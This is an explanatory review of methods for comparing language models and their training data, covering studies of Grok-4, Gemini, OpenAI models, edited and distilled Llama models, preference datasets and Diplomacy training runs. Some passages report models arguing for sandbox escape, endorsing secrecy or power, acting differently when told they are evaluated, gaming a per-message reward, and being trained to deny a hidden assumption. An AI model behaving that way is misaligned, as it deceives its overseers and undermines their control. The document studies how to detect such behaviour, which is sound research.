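KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty favours places where both models are confident but disagree. A language model then compares how the two models continue the text from those places. For the Gemini versions, this mostly revealed formatting differences, such as single or double dollar signs around formulas. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead aggregates differences in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, over many texts. It detected hidden training objectives, even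 on text unrelated to them, so comparing models token by token can reveal nontrivial differences.

| Method | Number of comparisons | Level of detail | Budget | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading pairs of answers | One or a few | Tone, length, accuracy, kind of advice | Low to start, but each comparison costs about the same again | Answers from both models |
| SAE on a reader model | Many, or repeated over time | Phrases, symbols, formatting, habits of speech | High to start, then low for each comparison | Answers from the models, plus a reader model and its SAE |
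| Both, with one judge | A few important ones | Both levels | The sum of the two, plus a larger bill for the judge | As for the SAE |
| Token probabilities, as in *Diff Mining* | Usually two models | From formatting to hidden training objectives | Both models must process the same texts | Probabilities or logits from both models |
| Agents that write their own prompts, as built by Google DeepMind | Two models | Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions | Many calls, with up to ten rounds of prompts per run | Freedom to send new prompts to both models |

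## What comparisons of model outputs have found

Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's responses to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of 2025. The judge accepted four of the SAE method's hypotheses. Each verified difference below is Grok-4's lead, in percentage points, over the next-highest model.

| Hypothesis about Grok-4's answers | Verified difference | Closest model |
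|---|---|---|
| Offer further help, often in the last line | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Ask for more context or details | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Add a disclaimer about reliability or subjectivity | 20.4 | Qwen3 235B, thinking version |
| Admit a misunderstanding or a failure to meet expectations | 19.3 | Qwen3 235B, thinking version |

Grok-4 offers help in more of its answers than GPT-5 does, by 46.3 percentage points. Since rates must lie between 0% and 100%, Grok-4 offers help in at least 46.3% of its answers and GPT-5 in at most 53.7%. The finding looks solid because the clustering method also found that Grok-4 ends answers with an invitation to continue more often than GPT-5, by 46.1 points.

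The first two hypotheses overlap, and the other two may not be separate habits either. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle doesn't otherwise mention a basket, answered it under more than one reading, and asked for more context if none of them was what the user had in mind. That request could count towards three of the four hypotheses. The phrases behind the last row, such as "not what you meant", more likely came from sentences beginning with "if", like this one, than from apologies, because these were answers to an opening message and there was usually no earlier answer to apologise for.

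Jiang and colleagues summarise the result as Grok-4 clarifying ambiguities more often than the other models. The diff supports this as a description of what Grok-4 writes, but it doesn't show that Grok-4 is better at noticing ambiguity, because a model could add the same closing line to every answer, even when the question is clear. One could test this by sorting the prompts into clear and ambiguous ones and comparing how often Grok-4 asks for context in each group.

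### Broken characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers

In the same comparison, the largest difference for GPT-OSS-120B was its use of tables, at 38.1 points. The second largest, at 35.4 points, was the garbled characters that may be an artefact of how the answers were saved. Neither of the language-model methods reported these characters, although at least a third of GPT-OSS's answers must have contained them. Language models may overlook such characters when comparing answers.

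The one example that Jiang and colleagues print suggests that the cause may be a decoding error. It ends in "0e2", which looks like what remains of 00e2, the Unicode number of "â", a letter that often appears when text is decoded wrongly. UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores a curly apostrophe, a long dash or a non-breaking hyphen as three bytes, starting with E2. A program that reads these bytes using an older encoding, with one byte per character, turns E2 into "â" and the other two bytes into other wrong characters.

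If this is what happened, GPT-OSS wrote ordinary typographic characters and a program garbled them afterwards. The models could still differ. If all ten sets of answers went through the same program, GPT-OSS must have used such characters in far more of its answers than the other models did, and the right hypothesis would be about its punctuation. If only GPT-OSS's answers went through the faulty program, the reported difference came from how the answers were processed. Decoding all the answers correctly and counting the long dashes and special hyphens would distinguish the two cases.

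### How the wording changes the number

Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna, the text-only chatbot it was fine-tuned from, and found that LLaVA-NeXT adds odd remarks about people in general. For example, it refused a request for sexual talk and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

The paper's main text describes this trait as nonsensical artifacts like "everybody" or "nobody", with a verified difference of 8.6 points. Its appendix describes what appears to be the same trait as an appeal to common or collective knowledge, with a difference of 15.9 points. The second wording is broader, so it probably covers many sensible sentences too. A reader who saw only the appendix would think the trait was almost twice as common and would hardly guess how strange the remarks are.

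The summarising method found smaller differences that matter more to users. LLaVA-NeXT's answers more often contained flawed reasoning (by 5.3 points) and significant factual errors (by 2.3 points). Any further training might have damaged the model's reasoning, so these results don't show that learning to handle images was the cause. Training Vicuna for equally long on text alone would provide a fairer comparison.

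### Telling Gemini that it is being evaluated

A safety test is less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Jiang and colleagues looked for such differences in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to programming problems. They compared its ordinary answers with its answers after a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. The system prompt was either "[You are being evaluated]" or "[You are being deployed in production]".

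With the evaluation line, Gemini's answers became 23.4 percentage points more likely to state the problem's objective, often with the phrase "The problem asks us to", and 22.3 points more likely to give a detailed step-by-step analysis. The deployment line had much the same effect. Answers became 18.2 points more likely to break the problem into steps or cases and 17.1 points more likely to announce a plan. Without the deployment comparison, the evaluation results could be mistaken for a sign that Gemini answers more carefully when told it is being tested.

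So the result doesn't show that Gemini treats evaluation specially. Any short system prompt might make its answers more structured, and adding a neutral line such as "[You are running on a server]" would test this. Subtracting 18.2 from 22.3 doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation, because the two numbers come from differently worded hypotheses. To isolate it, the judge would have to apply the same hypothesis to all three sets of answers. Suppose "The problem asks us to" appeared in 50% of answers with the evaluation line, 45% with the deployment line and 27% with neither. Only 5 points of the 23-point increase would be specific to evaluation.

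More structured answers also don't necessarily contain better code. For the evaluation line, the summarising method produced the hypotheses that solutions were more often correct and more often incomplete. The judge found differences of 3.7 points for correctness and 12.6 points for incompleteness. For the deployment line, incomplete or missing code was also more common, by 12.5 points. Perhaps the longer explanations left less room for code before the answers reached a length limit. The programming problems come with test cases, so running the programs would check correctness better than asking a judge.

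*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline in which AI agents find unexpected behaviours and explain them by editing the prompt. If removing a detail makes the behaviour disappear, that detail was part of the cause. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results of such edits no better than agents that read only the transcript.

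### Five generations of OpenAI models

To see how OpenAI's models had changed over time, Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 chat prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They kept only the latents whose frequency rose at every step from one model to the next, and ranked these by the total rise from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. A language model then relabeled the top 50, and an LLM judge checked the resulting hypotheses. Four traits became more common:

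- hyphenated compounds with a technical or conceptual meaning
- offers of further help tailored to the user's question
- layouts that resemble organised lists
- nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs, conditions or criticisms

The nuanced explanations became more common with each new model, while the tailored offers began with GPT-4.1. These offers are consistent with the Grok-4 result, in which GPT-5 was the most similar to Grok-4 of the nine other models in offering help.

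The steady rise is partly a result of the selection. Five random frequencies would be in rising order once in 120 times, so if 12,000 latents varied only by chance, about 100 would pass the first filter. Ranking by size should remove most of those, because chance differences between sets of 1,000 answers are usually small. A more serious problem is that the filter discards every trait that became less common or that rose and then fell. The four trends therefore can't show that OpenAI's models changed steadily overall.

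*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a trait that this filter would miss. It scored models on emotional-support conversations with a fixed set of measures, including how well the models held back advice. On that measure, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points. The drop wasn't typical of the industry either, since the most recent Anthropic models in the study didn't show it, and Qwen3.6-27B scored only 0.33 points below its predecessor.

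The relabeling is another possible source of error. All twenty examples in which the latent was active came from GPT-5, and all twenty in which it was inactive came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The label could therefore describe a difference between the two models that the latent doesn't detect. Using active and inactive examples from both models would avoid this. Longer answers could also contribute to the trends, since they leave more room for lists and hyphens.

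### The role-play experiment

Some changes appear only with certain kinds of prompts. To find them, Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and the other in the answer, that increasingly occurred together. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

P(i) is the share of prompts in which latent i is active, P(j) is the share of answers in which latent j is active, and P(i,j) is the share of prompt-answer pairs in which both are. NPMI is 0 if the latents are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for role-play, 4% of answers describe objects as if they were alive, and 1.5% of pairs have both. If the two were unrelated, 0.08% of pairs would have both. The actual share is 18.75 times that, so NPMI is ln(18.75) divided by −ln(0.015),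 or about 0.70.

About 70 pairs passed thresholds for strength and frequency and had an NPMI that rose across the models. Jiang and colleagues chose one from near the top of the list, "largely out of interest". It linked role-play prompts with the latent for describing objects and settings as if they were alive. The frequency threshold was only 1%, or about ten of the 1,000 prompts, so the original evidence for a pair could be limited.

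They therefore tested the idea on new texts. GPT-4o wrote 185 role-play prompts, all five models answered them, and the judge checked each answer for personified objects. These became more common over the model generations and appeared in almost every GPT-5 answer. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the four general trends, because the hypothesis was formed before the texts were generated.

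It is less clear that role-play is the cause. GPT-4o was told to write prompts that encourage "immersive storytelling", so GPT-5 might personify objects just as often in any creative writing. Giving the models story prompts without a character to play would test this. The experiment also confirms only one pair, and the other 70 or so may be less reliable.

### Reasoning distillation

In the studies described so far, researchers compared finished models and could only guess why they differed. Pope and colleagues instead started from three known modifications and looked for their side effects. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

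| Modification | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.588) | 0.7 (0.578) |

The counts don't directly measure how much each model changed. Pope and colleagues used 120 texts per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning, and smaller differences can pass when there are more texts. This may partly explain why editing has more accepted hypotheses than distillation on BOLD.

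DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by its larger model R1, a process called reasoning distillation. As expected, the distilled model stayed on the subject and reasoned step by step. It also described itself as an AI without goals or feelings, favored human oversight, and rejected harm and deception more consistently than the original Llama, which often took on human personas and sometimes endorsed secrecy or the pursuit of power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of R1's training on human feedback passed to the smaller model along with the reasoning.

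But the original was a base model, trained to continue text and not yet to act as an assistant. Almost any assistant training would teach it to stay on the subject and call itself an AI. Comparing the distilled model with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B would help separate the effects of learning to reason from those of becoming an assistant. The distilled model also occasionally introduced the rhetoric of the Chinese Communist Party, which may be more specific to DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

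The diff also detected changes that a standard test had missed. The Persona prompts come from a benchmark that measures how likely a model is to agree with a statement. Agreement with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the hypothesis that the original tended to endorse or reject these statements bluntly, while the distilled model analysed their terms and social consequences, had an AUC of 0.90. The benchmark did show a change for statements against LGBTQ rights, where agreement fell by 0.316. According to the hypothesis for those statements, the original also sometimes repeated derogatory language, while the distilled model emphasised inclusion and legal protection.

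### Ten edited facts

Pope and colleagues made ten edits to Llama 3 8B using ROME, a knowledge-editing method that changes a model's weights directly to replace a stored fact. One edit had Abel Seyler living in Tirana, Albania, when he died, and another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan at his death. The model's accuracy in giving the new facts rose from 36% to 98%.

After the edit, the model brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when writing about unrelated subjects. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales. Pope and colleagues link these countries to the edited facts, and suggest that the questionnaires may come from the question format of the editing prompts.

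Both explanations are plausible, but the diff doesn't test them. For example, none of the ten new answers mentions Belarus. Repeating the experiment with cities in South America would help identify the cause. If the edited model then started to write about Peruvian politics, the targets of the edits would be the likely cause. If it still wrote about the Soviet Union, the cause would have to be something else.

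Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model became more willing to justify harm and deception. The most alarming hypothesis came from prompts about escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI system can do. It held that the original model treated sandboxes as a technical safety measure, while the edited model more often described them as imprisonment and argued for escape. But this hypothesis had an AUC of only 0.584 on those prompts and 0.492 on others, where 0.5 is chance. The evidence that editing a few facts made the model write about Albania is much stronger than the evidence that it made the model argue for escape.

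The benchmark again showed almost no change, with agreement shifting by about 0.015 on average. A different routine check did give some warning, because the model's answers about similar but unrelated subjects were only 80% stable on average after the edits. The edits had therefore affected more than the ten facts.

### Unlearning, and what an empty list means

The third modified model was the version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. The BOLD hypotheses describe its answers as vague and unfinished, but none mentions Harry Potter. The differences are small, with a highest AUC of 0.644. An auditor with only these hypotheses would learn that the model had become worse at completing factual sentences, but not what it had been trained to forget.

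The method reported no differences on the Persona prompts, which is reassuring because it could have reported spurious ones. But with 400 texts per hypothesis, an isolated difference needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, so the method could have missed smaller changes in the model's values or personality.

Pope and colleagues may also have found almost no differences on TruthfulQA because their test accepts a hypothesis only if it separates the models in the stated direction. TruthfulQA's questions invite mistakes, and the proposer sometimes described these kinds of mistakes in wording that left the direction unclear. The judge could then separate the models but get them the wrong way round, giving an AUC below 0.5. The average AUC over all TruthfulQA hypotheses was 0.47, so some of the rejected ones may describe real differences. A test that accepts either direction would find them, and someone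 could then correct the wording.

### Google's comparisons of its own models

Developers have begun to publish comparisons of their own models. In 2026, Google DeepMind compared several pairs of Gemini models using an agent that writes its own prompts. It ran the agent 50 times for each pair and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings.

One difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro was when they gave crisis helplines. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to give instructions for violence or weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, even though the user hadn't mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and gave helplines only when the user explicitly mentioned self-harm. This looks like an improvement, but Gemini 3 Pro might also offer less help to people who only hint at their distress. Testing both models on prompts with indirect signs of distress would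 show whether it does.

Other findings were about writing. Asked for an enthusiastic diary entry or spoken script, Gemini 3 Pro often added emojis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used capital letters and exclamation marks. In stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and very often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name. A simple text search can count how often the name appears, just as Kempf and colleagues counted tables in the outputs of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

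Google DeepMind reports that the findings held up in spot checks, but it doesn't give verified differences for them, and some are worded very strongly. For example, Gemini 3 Flash reportedly meets an exact word or character limit "every single time", but a model that succeeded 90% of the time would still have a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. The comparison with 2.5 Flash, which often missed the limit, is more convincing than the claim of perfection.

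When a user pasted two lines of Python code with the second line wrongly unindented, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the error, but Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the two lines as one and concluded that the code was fine. The reported explanation is Markdown, a formatting language in which a single line break counts as a space. As with GPT-OSS's broken characters, the source of the problem is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have learned to read prompts that way, or software may have joined the lines before they reached it. Google can check by looking at the text the model received, but an outside tester who has only the answers cannot.

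## What comparisons of training data have found

People with access to a model's training data can look there for the cause of a habit, which someone who sees only the model's answers can usually only guess. A training set has no obvious second collection to compare it with, so they have to choose how to split it. They can compare examples that contain a strange phrase with examples that don't, answers that people preferred with answers they rejected, or transcripts from early in training with later ones. They can also compare human writing with machine writing to find the features that identify machine writing.

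### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of the examples that the Allen Institute for AI used to turn Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Each example is a prompt with a response for the model to imitate.

They didn't know what to look for, so they began by searching the unsplit data for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses. They scored each pair with NPMI, which also linked role-play prompts to personified objects in OpenAI's models.

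Suppose a latent for lists is active in 800 of the 10,000 prompts, a latent for hope in 300 of the responses, and both in 240 examples, or 2.4%. If the two were unrelated, about 24 examples would have both. The pair is therefore ten times as common as chance predicts:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\ln 10}{-\ln 0.024}=\frac{2.30}{3.73}\approx 0.62$$

Pairs of rare latents can get high scores by chance. If two latents are each active in only one example, and it is the same example, their NPMI is 1, the highest possible. The group therefore leaves out very rare latents, as well as very common ones, according to its earlier forum post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*.

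With 65,536 latents on each side, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs. Many of the high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as questions about dogs and answers about pets, so the method keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. A person still has to read examples of the remaining pairs, since some score highly only because a label is wrong.

One odd correlation in the Tulu data was between latents for math, lists and LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas) in the prompts and latents for hope in the responses. It arose because many responses to math prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues traced this sentence to a formatting instruction for the model that had generated those responses. They couldn't tell whether Tulu's developers meant Tulu to learn the phrase.

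A language model that read the same data in batches of 1,000 missed this correlation. It proposed 100 others, such as translation requests receiving translations and math problems receiving step-by-step derivations. These are true of the data but wouldn't help anyone debug it.

Once the phrase was known, Jiang and colleagues could use it to split the dataset. They compared parts of the dataset, looked at further correlations, and identified five features of a prompt that might trigger the phrase, including being a math problem, having several parts, containing LaTeX and featuring a character.

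The dataset alone can't show which of these the model will respond to. If every response containing the phrase answers a math problem with several parts and a character, a model could fit the data equally well by reacting to the math, the parts, the character or some combination. New prompts can separate these possibilities because they can include combinations the training data may lack, such as a coding question with several parts and a character.

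Jiang and colleagues wrote prompts that varied the five features and gave them to Tulu 3. Tulu used the phrase, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. Questions with several parts and a character triggered it even when they were about coding, and questions with neither triggered it less often. Tulu had therefore partly learned to associate the phrase with the form of the question, although the phrase appeared with math in the examples that first revealed it.

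The phrase is harmless, but the same kind of search can point to more serious problems. In 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, a dataset with toxicity labels, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. A classifier trained on such comments might learn to treat any mention of religion as a sign of abuse. Testing this prediction would require giving such a classifier polite comments about religion.

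### What people's votes reward

The Tulu examples show a model what to write, whereas preference data records which of two answers people liked better. Training on preference data makes the model's answers more like the preferred ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a method related to HypotheSAEs to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively right answers, such as math and coding problems.

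For each pair of answers, the method subtracts one dense embedding from the other. It then trains an SAE on these differences, so each latent represents a way two answers to the same prompt differ. Each SAE has only 32 latents because larger SAEs produced more redundant and less readable ones. About four latents are active for an average pair. A language model labels each latent from five pairs, and the method drops labels that don't predict the latent's values on new pairs.

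These latents are informative even without the votes, because people can only express a preference about something that varies. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the votes can't show whether people would have liked a religious one. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they varied more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice.

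To find what people prefer, Movva and colleagues fit a regression for each latent:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)$$

Here z is the latent's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a general preference for long answers from looking like a preference for everything that long answers contain. The table gives some of the results in percentage points of win rate, the share of votes an answer wins.

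| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
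| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

The preferences recorded in these datasets conflict. LMArena's voters penalize refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators penalize answers that comply with unethical requests. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several preference datasets, so they may unknowingly train a model on contradictory signals.

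Averages can hide disagreement within a dataset too. Overall, Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The 32 latents capture much, but not all, of the information in the votes. They predict the preferred answer with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, which is a language model fine-tuned to predict people's preferences. Some annotators in Community Alignment also wrote down their reasons, which the SAE never received. An LLM judge matched 60% of these reasons to at least one of the pair's four active latents. The judge was fairly lenient, since it still matched 33% when given four random inactive latents instead.

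*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) had already described preference data by prompting a language model. When Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches, the SAE found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences, and only the SAE found the unsafe ones in LMArena. However, this finding doesn't require an SAE, since they note that another group had also found LMArena votes at odds with safety by prompting language models and clustering the results.

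### Changing the votes and training again

In the pairs with the largest values of this latent, Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer over the refusal. Chatbots sometimes refuse reasonable requests, but that does not explain the dislike of refusals in these pairs.

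They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on these votes. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, it chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal latent and trained the model again, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in its other scores.

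This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Adding random errors to the votes should at most pull a score of 8.9% towards 25%, so the rise to 46.2% must come from what those particular pairs contain. But the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained on that model's scores would be.

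The same votes determine LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Correcting them raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 Elo points, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro, and changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. These results don't settle whether a leaderboard should correct its votes, since the original ranking reflects what voters chose.

Community Alignment's annotators may have disliked answers that mentioned sustainability because the mentions were irrelevant, rather than out of indifference to the environment. In the examples, sustainability had little to do with the question, and 75% of the annotators describe themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to score mentions of sustainability lower in general, including when someone asks about it. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even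 if it isn't the reason for people's choices.

### Transcripts of a model learning Diplomacy

In reinforcement learning, a model's training data consists of transcripts of its own attempts. Yan and colleagues studied 6,400 transcripts from two runs in which Qwen3-235B was trained to play Diplomacy. The model improved in only one of the runs, and they used 900 transcripts from that run for most of the analysis.

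The latents detected habits of speech, and the language model's summaries described strategies. Both methods also found faults. The latents detected corrupted text and messages in other languages, and the summaries described invalid orders and confusion about which phase the game was in.

The model received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and a latent showed that it began to send duplicate messages. Yan and colleagues investigated and found that it had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points. Text searches confirmed both trends. The rewarded habit seems to have spread to a similar, unrewarded action.

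Another possible explanation is that useless diary entries became more common just because they appeared in transcripts that scored well for other reasons. The training method scores each transcript as a whole against others from the same starting position, and makes everything in the better ones more likely. Training again without the reward for messages would help to decide between the two explanations, because under the first, the duplicate entries should disappear along with the duplicate messages.

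Comparing the two runs revealed why one had failed. The successful model had learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game, and the other hadn't. A latent for this tool began to differ between the runs at batch 6 of 25, while their rewards stayed similar until batch 9. Training cost about $30,000 in total, so a warning three batches earlier could save a significant amount. But there was only one run of each kind, and the researchers already knew which one had failed. Somebody watching only the failing run would have had to realise that this latent, out of 262,000, should be rising.

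### Did the hypotheses help anyone?

The volunteers who had to pick the later of two excerpts were right about 48% of the time without help. They were right every time when given the hypothesis that the model increasingly divides the map into spheres of influence, but wrong every time when given the hypothesis that it has less and less trouble with its tools.

Both hypotheses whose names began with "decreasing" lowered accuracy, possibly because a reader using one has to pick the excerpt that lacks the behaviour, and a 250-token excerpt can lack a behaviour for many reasons. There were few responses for each hypothesis, so the extreme scores are rough estimates.

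Yan and colleagues also chose ten behaviours from the SAE hypotheses, such as building coalitions, and added them to the instructions of a Qwen3 model that had never trained on the game. Its average score rose about 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games per condition, but it describes ten. With ten games, the reported averages and spreads give a p-value of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, if the spreads are standard deviations.

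Even if the improvement is real, the experiment added all ten behaviours at once, so it can't show which of them helped. A control group with ten equally sensible pieces of advice from another source would show whether the improvement depended on these hypotheses or would have come from other advice too.

### Differences that hold only in one collection

Researchers have many collections of human and machine-written texts, which makes these texts especially good for testing whether a difference carries over to new data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a detector that runs a text through Gemma 2 2B and takes the largest value of each SAE latent at four layers. It uses these values to predict whether a machine wrote the text. The detector uses only latents whose labels predict their activity well, so a person can read the reasons for each decision.

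The training texts were human writing and the output of 41 language models. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of human texts. RAID is a separate benchmark.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | New test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Counts of punctuation, grammar and function words | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
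| Readable latents, ready-made SAEs | 75.5% | 61.3% | 78.6% |
| Readable latents, SAEs fine-tuned on the training texts | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

The fine-tuned Gemma was almost perfect on familiar texts but missed nearly half of the machine-written ones in the new test set. It must have relied partly on differences peculiar to its training collection. Testing it on held-out texts from the same collection couldn't have revealed this. The best SAE detector did worse than Gemma on familiar texts but much better on the new ones. It even did better on the new texts than on familiar ones, so the new texts may have been easier for it.

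A difference found with readable latents may not carry over to other datasets. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a latent predicted whether a text was human- or machine-written but was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. That could reflect a real difference in how machines punctuate, or just how someone prepared the files.

A narrow collection makes such mistakes harder to notice. On academic peer reviews, even the simple counts caught nearly all reviews written by GPT-4o while flagging only 1% of human ones. When two groups differ in so many ways, a detector can succeed using almost any of the differences, so its score is weak evidence of which ones would hold elsewhere.

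Experiments can avoid part of this problem. The study that Carlson reanalysed chose at random which professionals could use ChatGPT for their emails. The two groups should therefore have been alike in other respects, so if a phrase was more common in the group with ChatGPT, access to it was probably the cause. Ordinary collections of human and machine text are rarely randomised in this way, so differences between them may have other causes.

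### From the data to the model

In the Tulu and LMArena cases, models trained on the data learned what the data diff had found. But researchers followed up these findings because they looked promising, so the cases don't show how often a data diff correctly predicts what a model will learn.

The size of a difference across a whole dataset can also mislead. In the made-up Tulu example, the latent for hope is active in 3% of all responses, which wouldn't exceed the threshold of 0.03 that Jiang and colleagues use for comparing collections. But it is active in 30% of the responses to prompts with lists (240 of 800). A model that imitates its data well would express hope in about 30% of its answers to such prompts, so the rate within a kind of prompt is a better guide to the model's behaviour than the rate across the whole dataset.

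Predicting how far a habit will spread is harder. The Tulu correlation did not imply that the phrase would turn up in answers to coding questions, and the reward for messages gave no reason to expect duplicate diary entries. Looking inside the model may help. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes probes that estimate, from a model's activations, the feedback signal it has learned. Researchers can then compare that estimate with the feedback the model actually received.

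A difference in training data is only a possible cause of a model's behavior until someone tests the model. The easiest test is to prompt the trained model, as Jiang and colleagues did. This shows whether the model has the habit, but not whether those training examples caused it. In Tulu's case, the phrase is so specific that another source is hard to imagine. A vaguer habit, such as overconfidence, could have many sources. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's annotators dislike uncertain answers, which fits earlier evidence that training on this dataset makes models overconfident, but this dislike may be only part of the reason.

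Training a second model gives a clearer answer if only the suspected cause changes. For Tulu, one could delete "I hope it is correct" from the responses and keep everything else. Removing every example that contains the phrase would also remove a lot of math, which alone might make the new model differ from the old one.

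## Differences that a fixed set of prompts does not bring out

Data diffing sometimes misses a change that researchers already know training made to a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing this when asked. Their main training data was 500 questions that users might ask about themselves, with answers suited to a woman. For example, the answer about daily iron intake is 18 mg, while a twin model trained to assume a male user learned to answer 8 mg. The training worked. On 400 new questions with two possible answers, such as which sex chromosomes the user has, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original Gemma when it was told the user's gender.

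Kempf and colleagues compared the female-user model with the original on their 1,000 WildChat prompts. Neither their language-model pipeline nor the SAE method found the model's assumption that the user is female. Both reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and poorer. The pipeline's hypothesis about shorter answers applied to 83.0% of the held-out prompts and pointed to the right model 97.3% of the time. Other hypotheses were that the fine-tuned model repeats itself and that the original explains complex ideas in a more structured way. These differences are real, but they are side effects of the training.

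### Why both methods missed the assumption

Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the model assumed a female user when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption, so they collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from each model, or 11,400 per model. They then had a judge check the answers for the assumption.

The behavior appeared in less than 7% of either model's answers, and the original Gemma showed it about as often as the fine-tuned one. A second check, on 513 prompts rated most suitable out of nearly 20,000, gave the same result. This is a worse problem than rarity, because the two models barely differed even on these prompts.

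One of those prompts suggests a reason. It asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco for the user's travel guide. The fine-tuned model assumed the user was female in 30% of its answers, for instance by giving advice that began "As a woman". But a travel guide is for other people, so the user's gender hardly matters. The model learned this assumption from questions about the user and may not apply it much elsewhere.

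The judge was also inconsistent, so the measured rates are rough. For example, two answers about what to pack for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female user.

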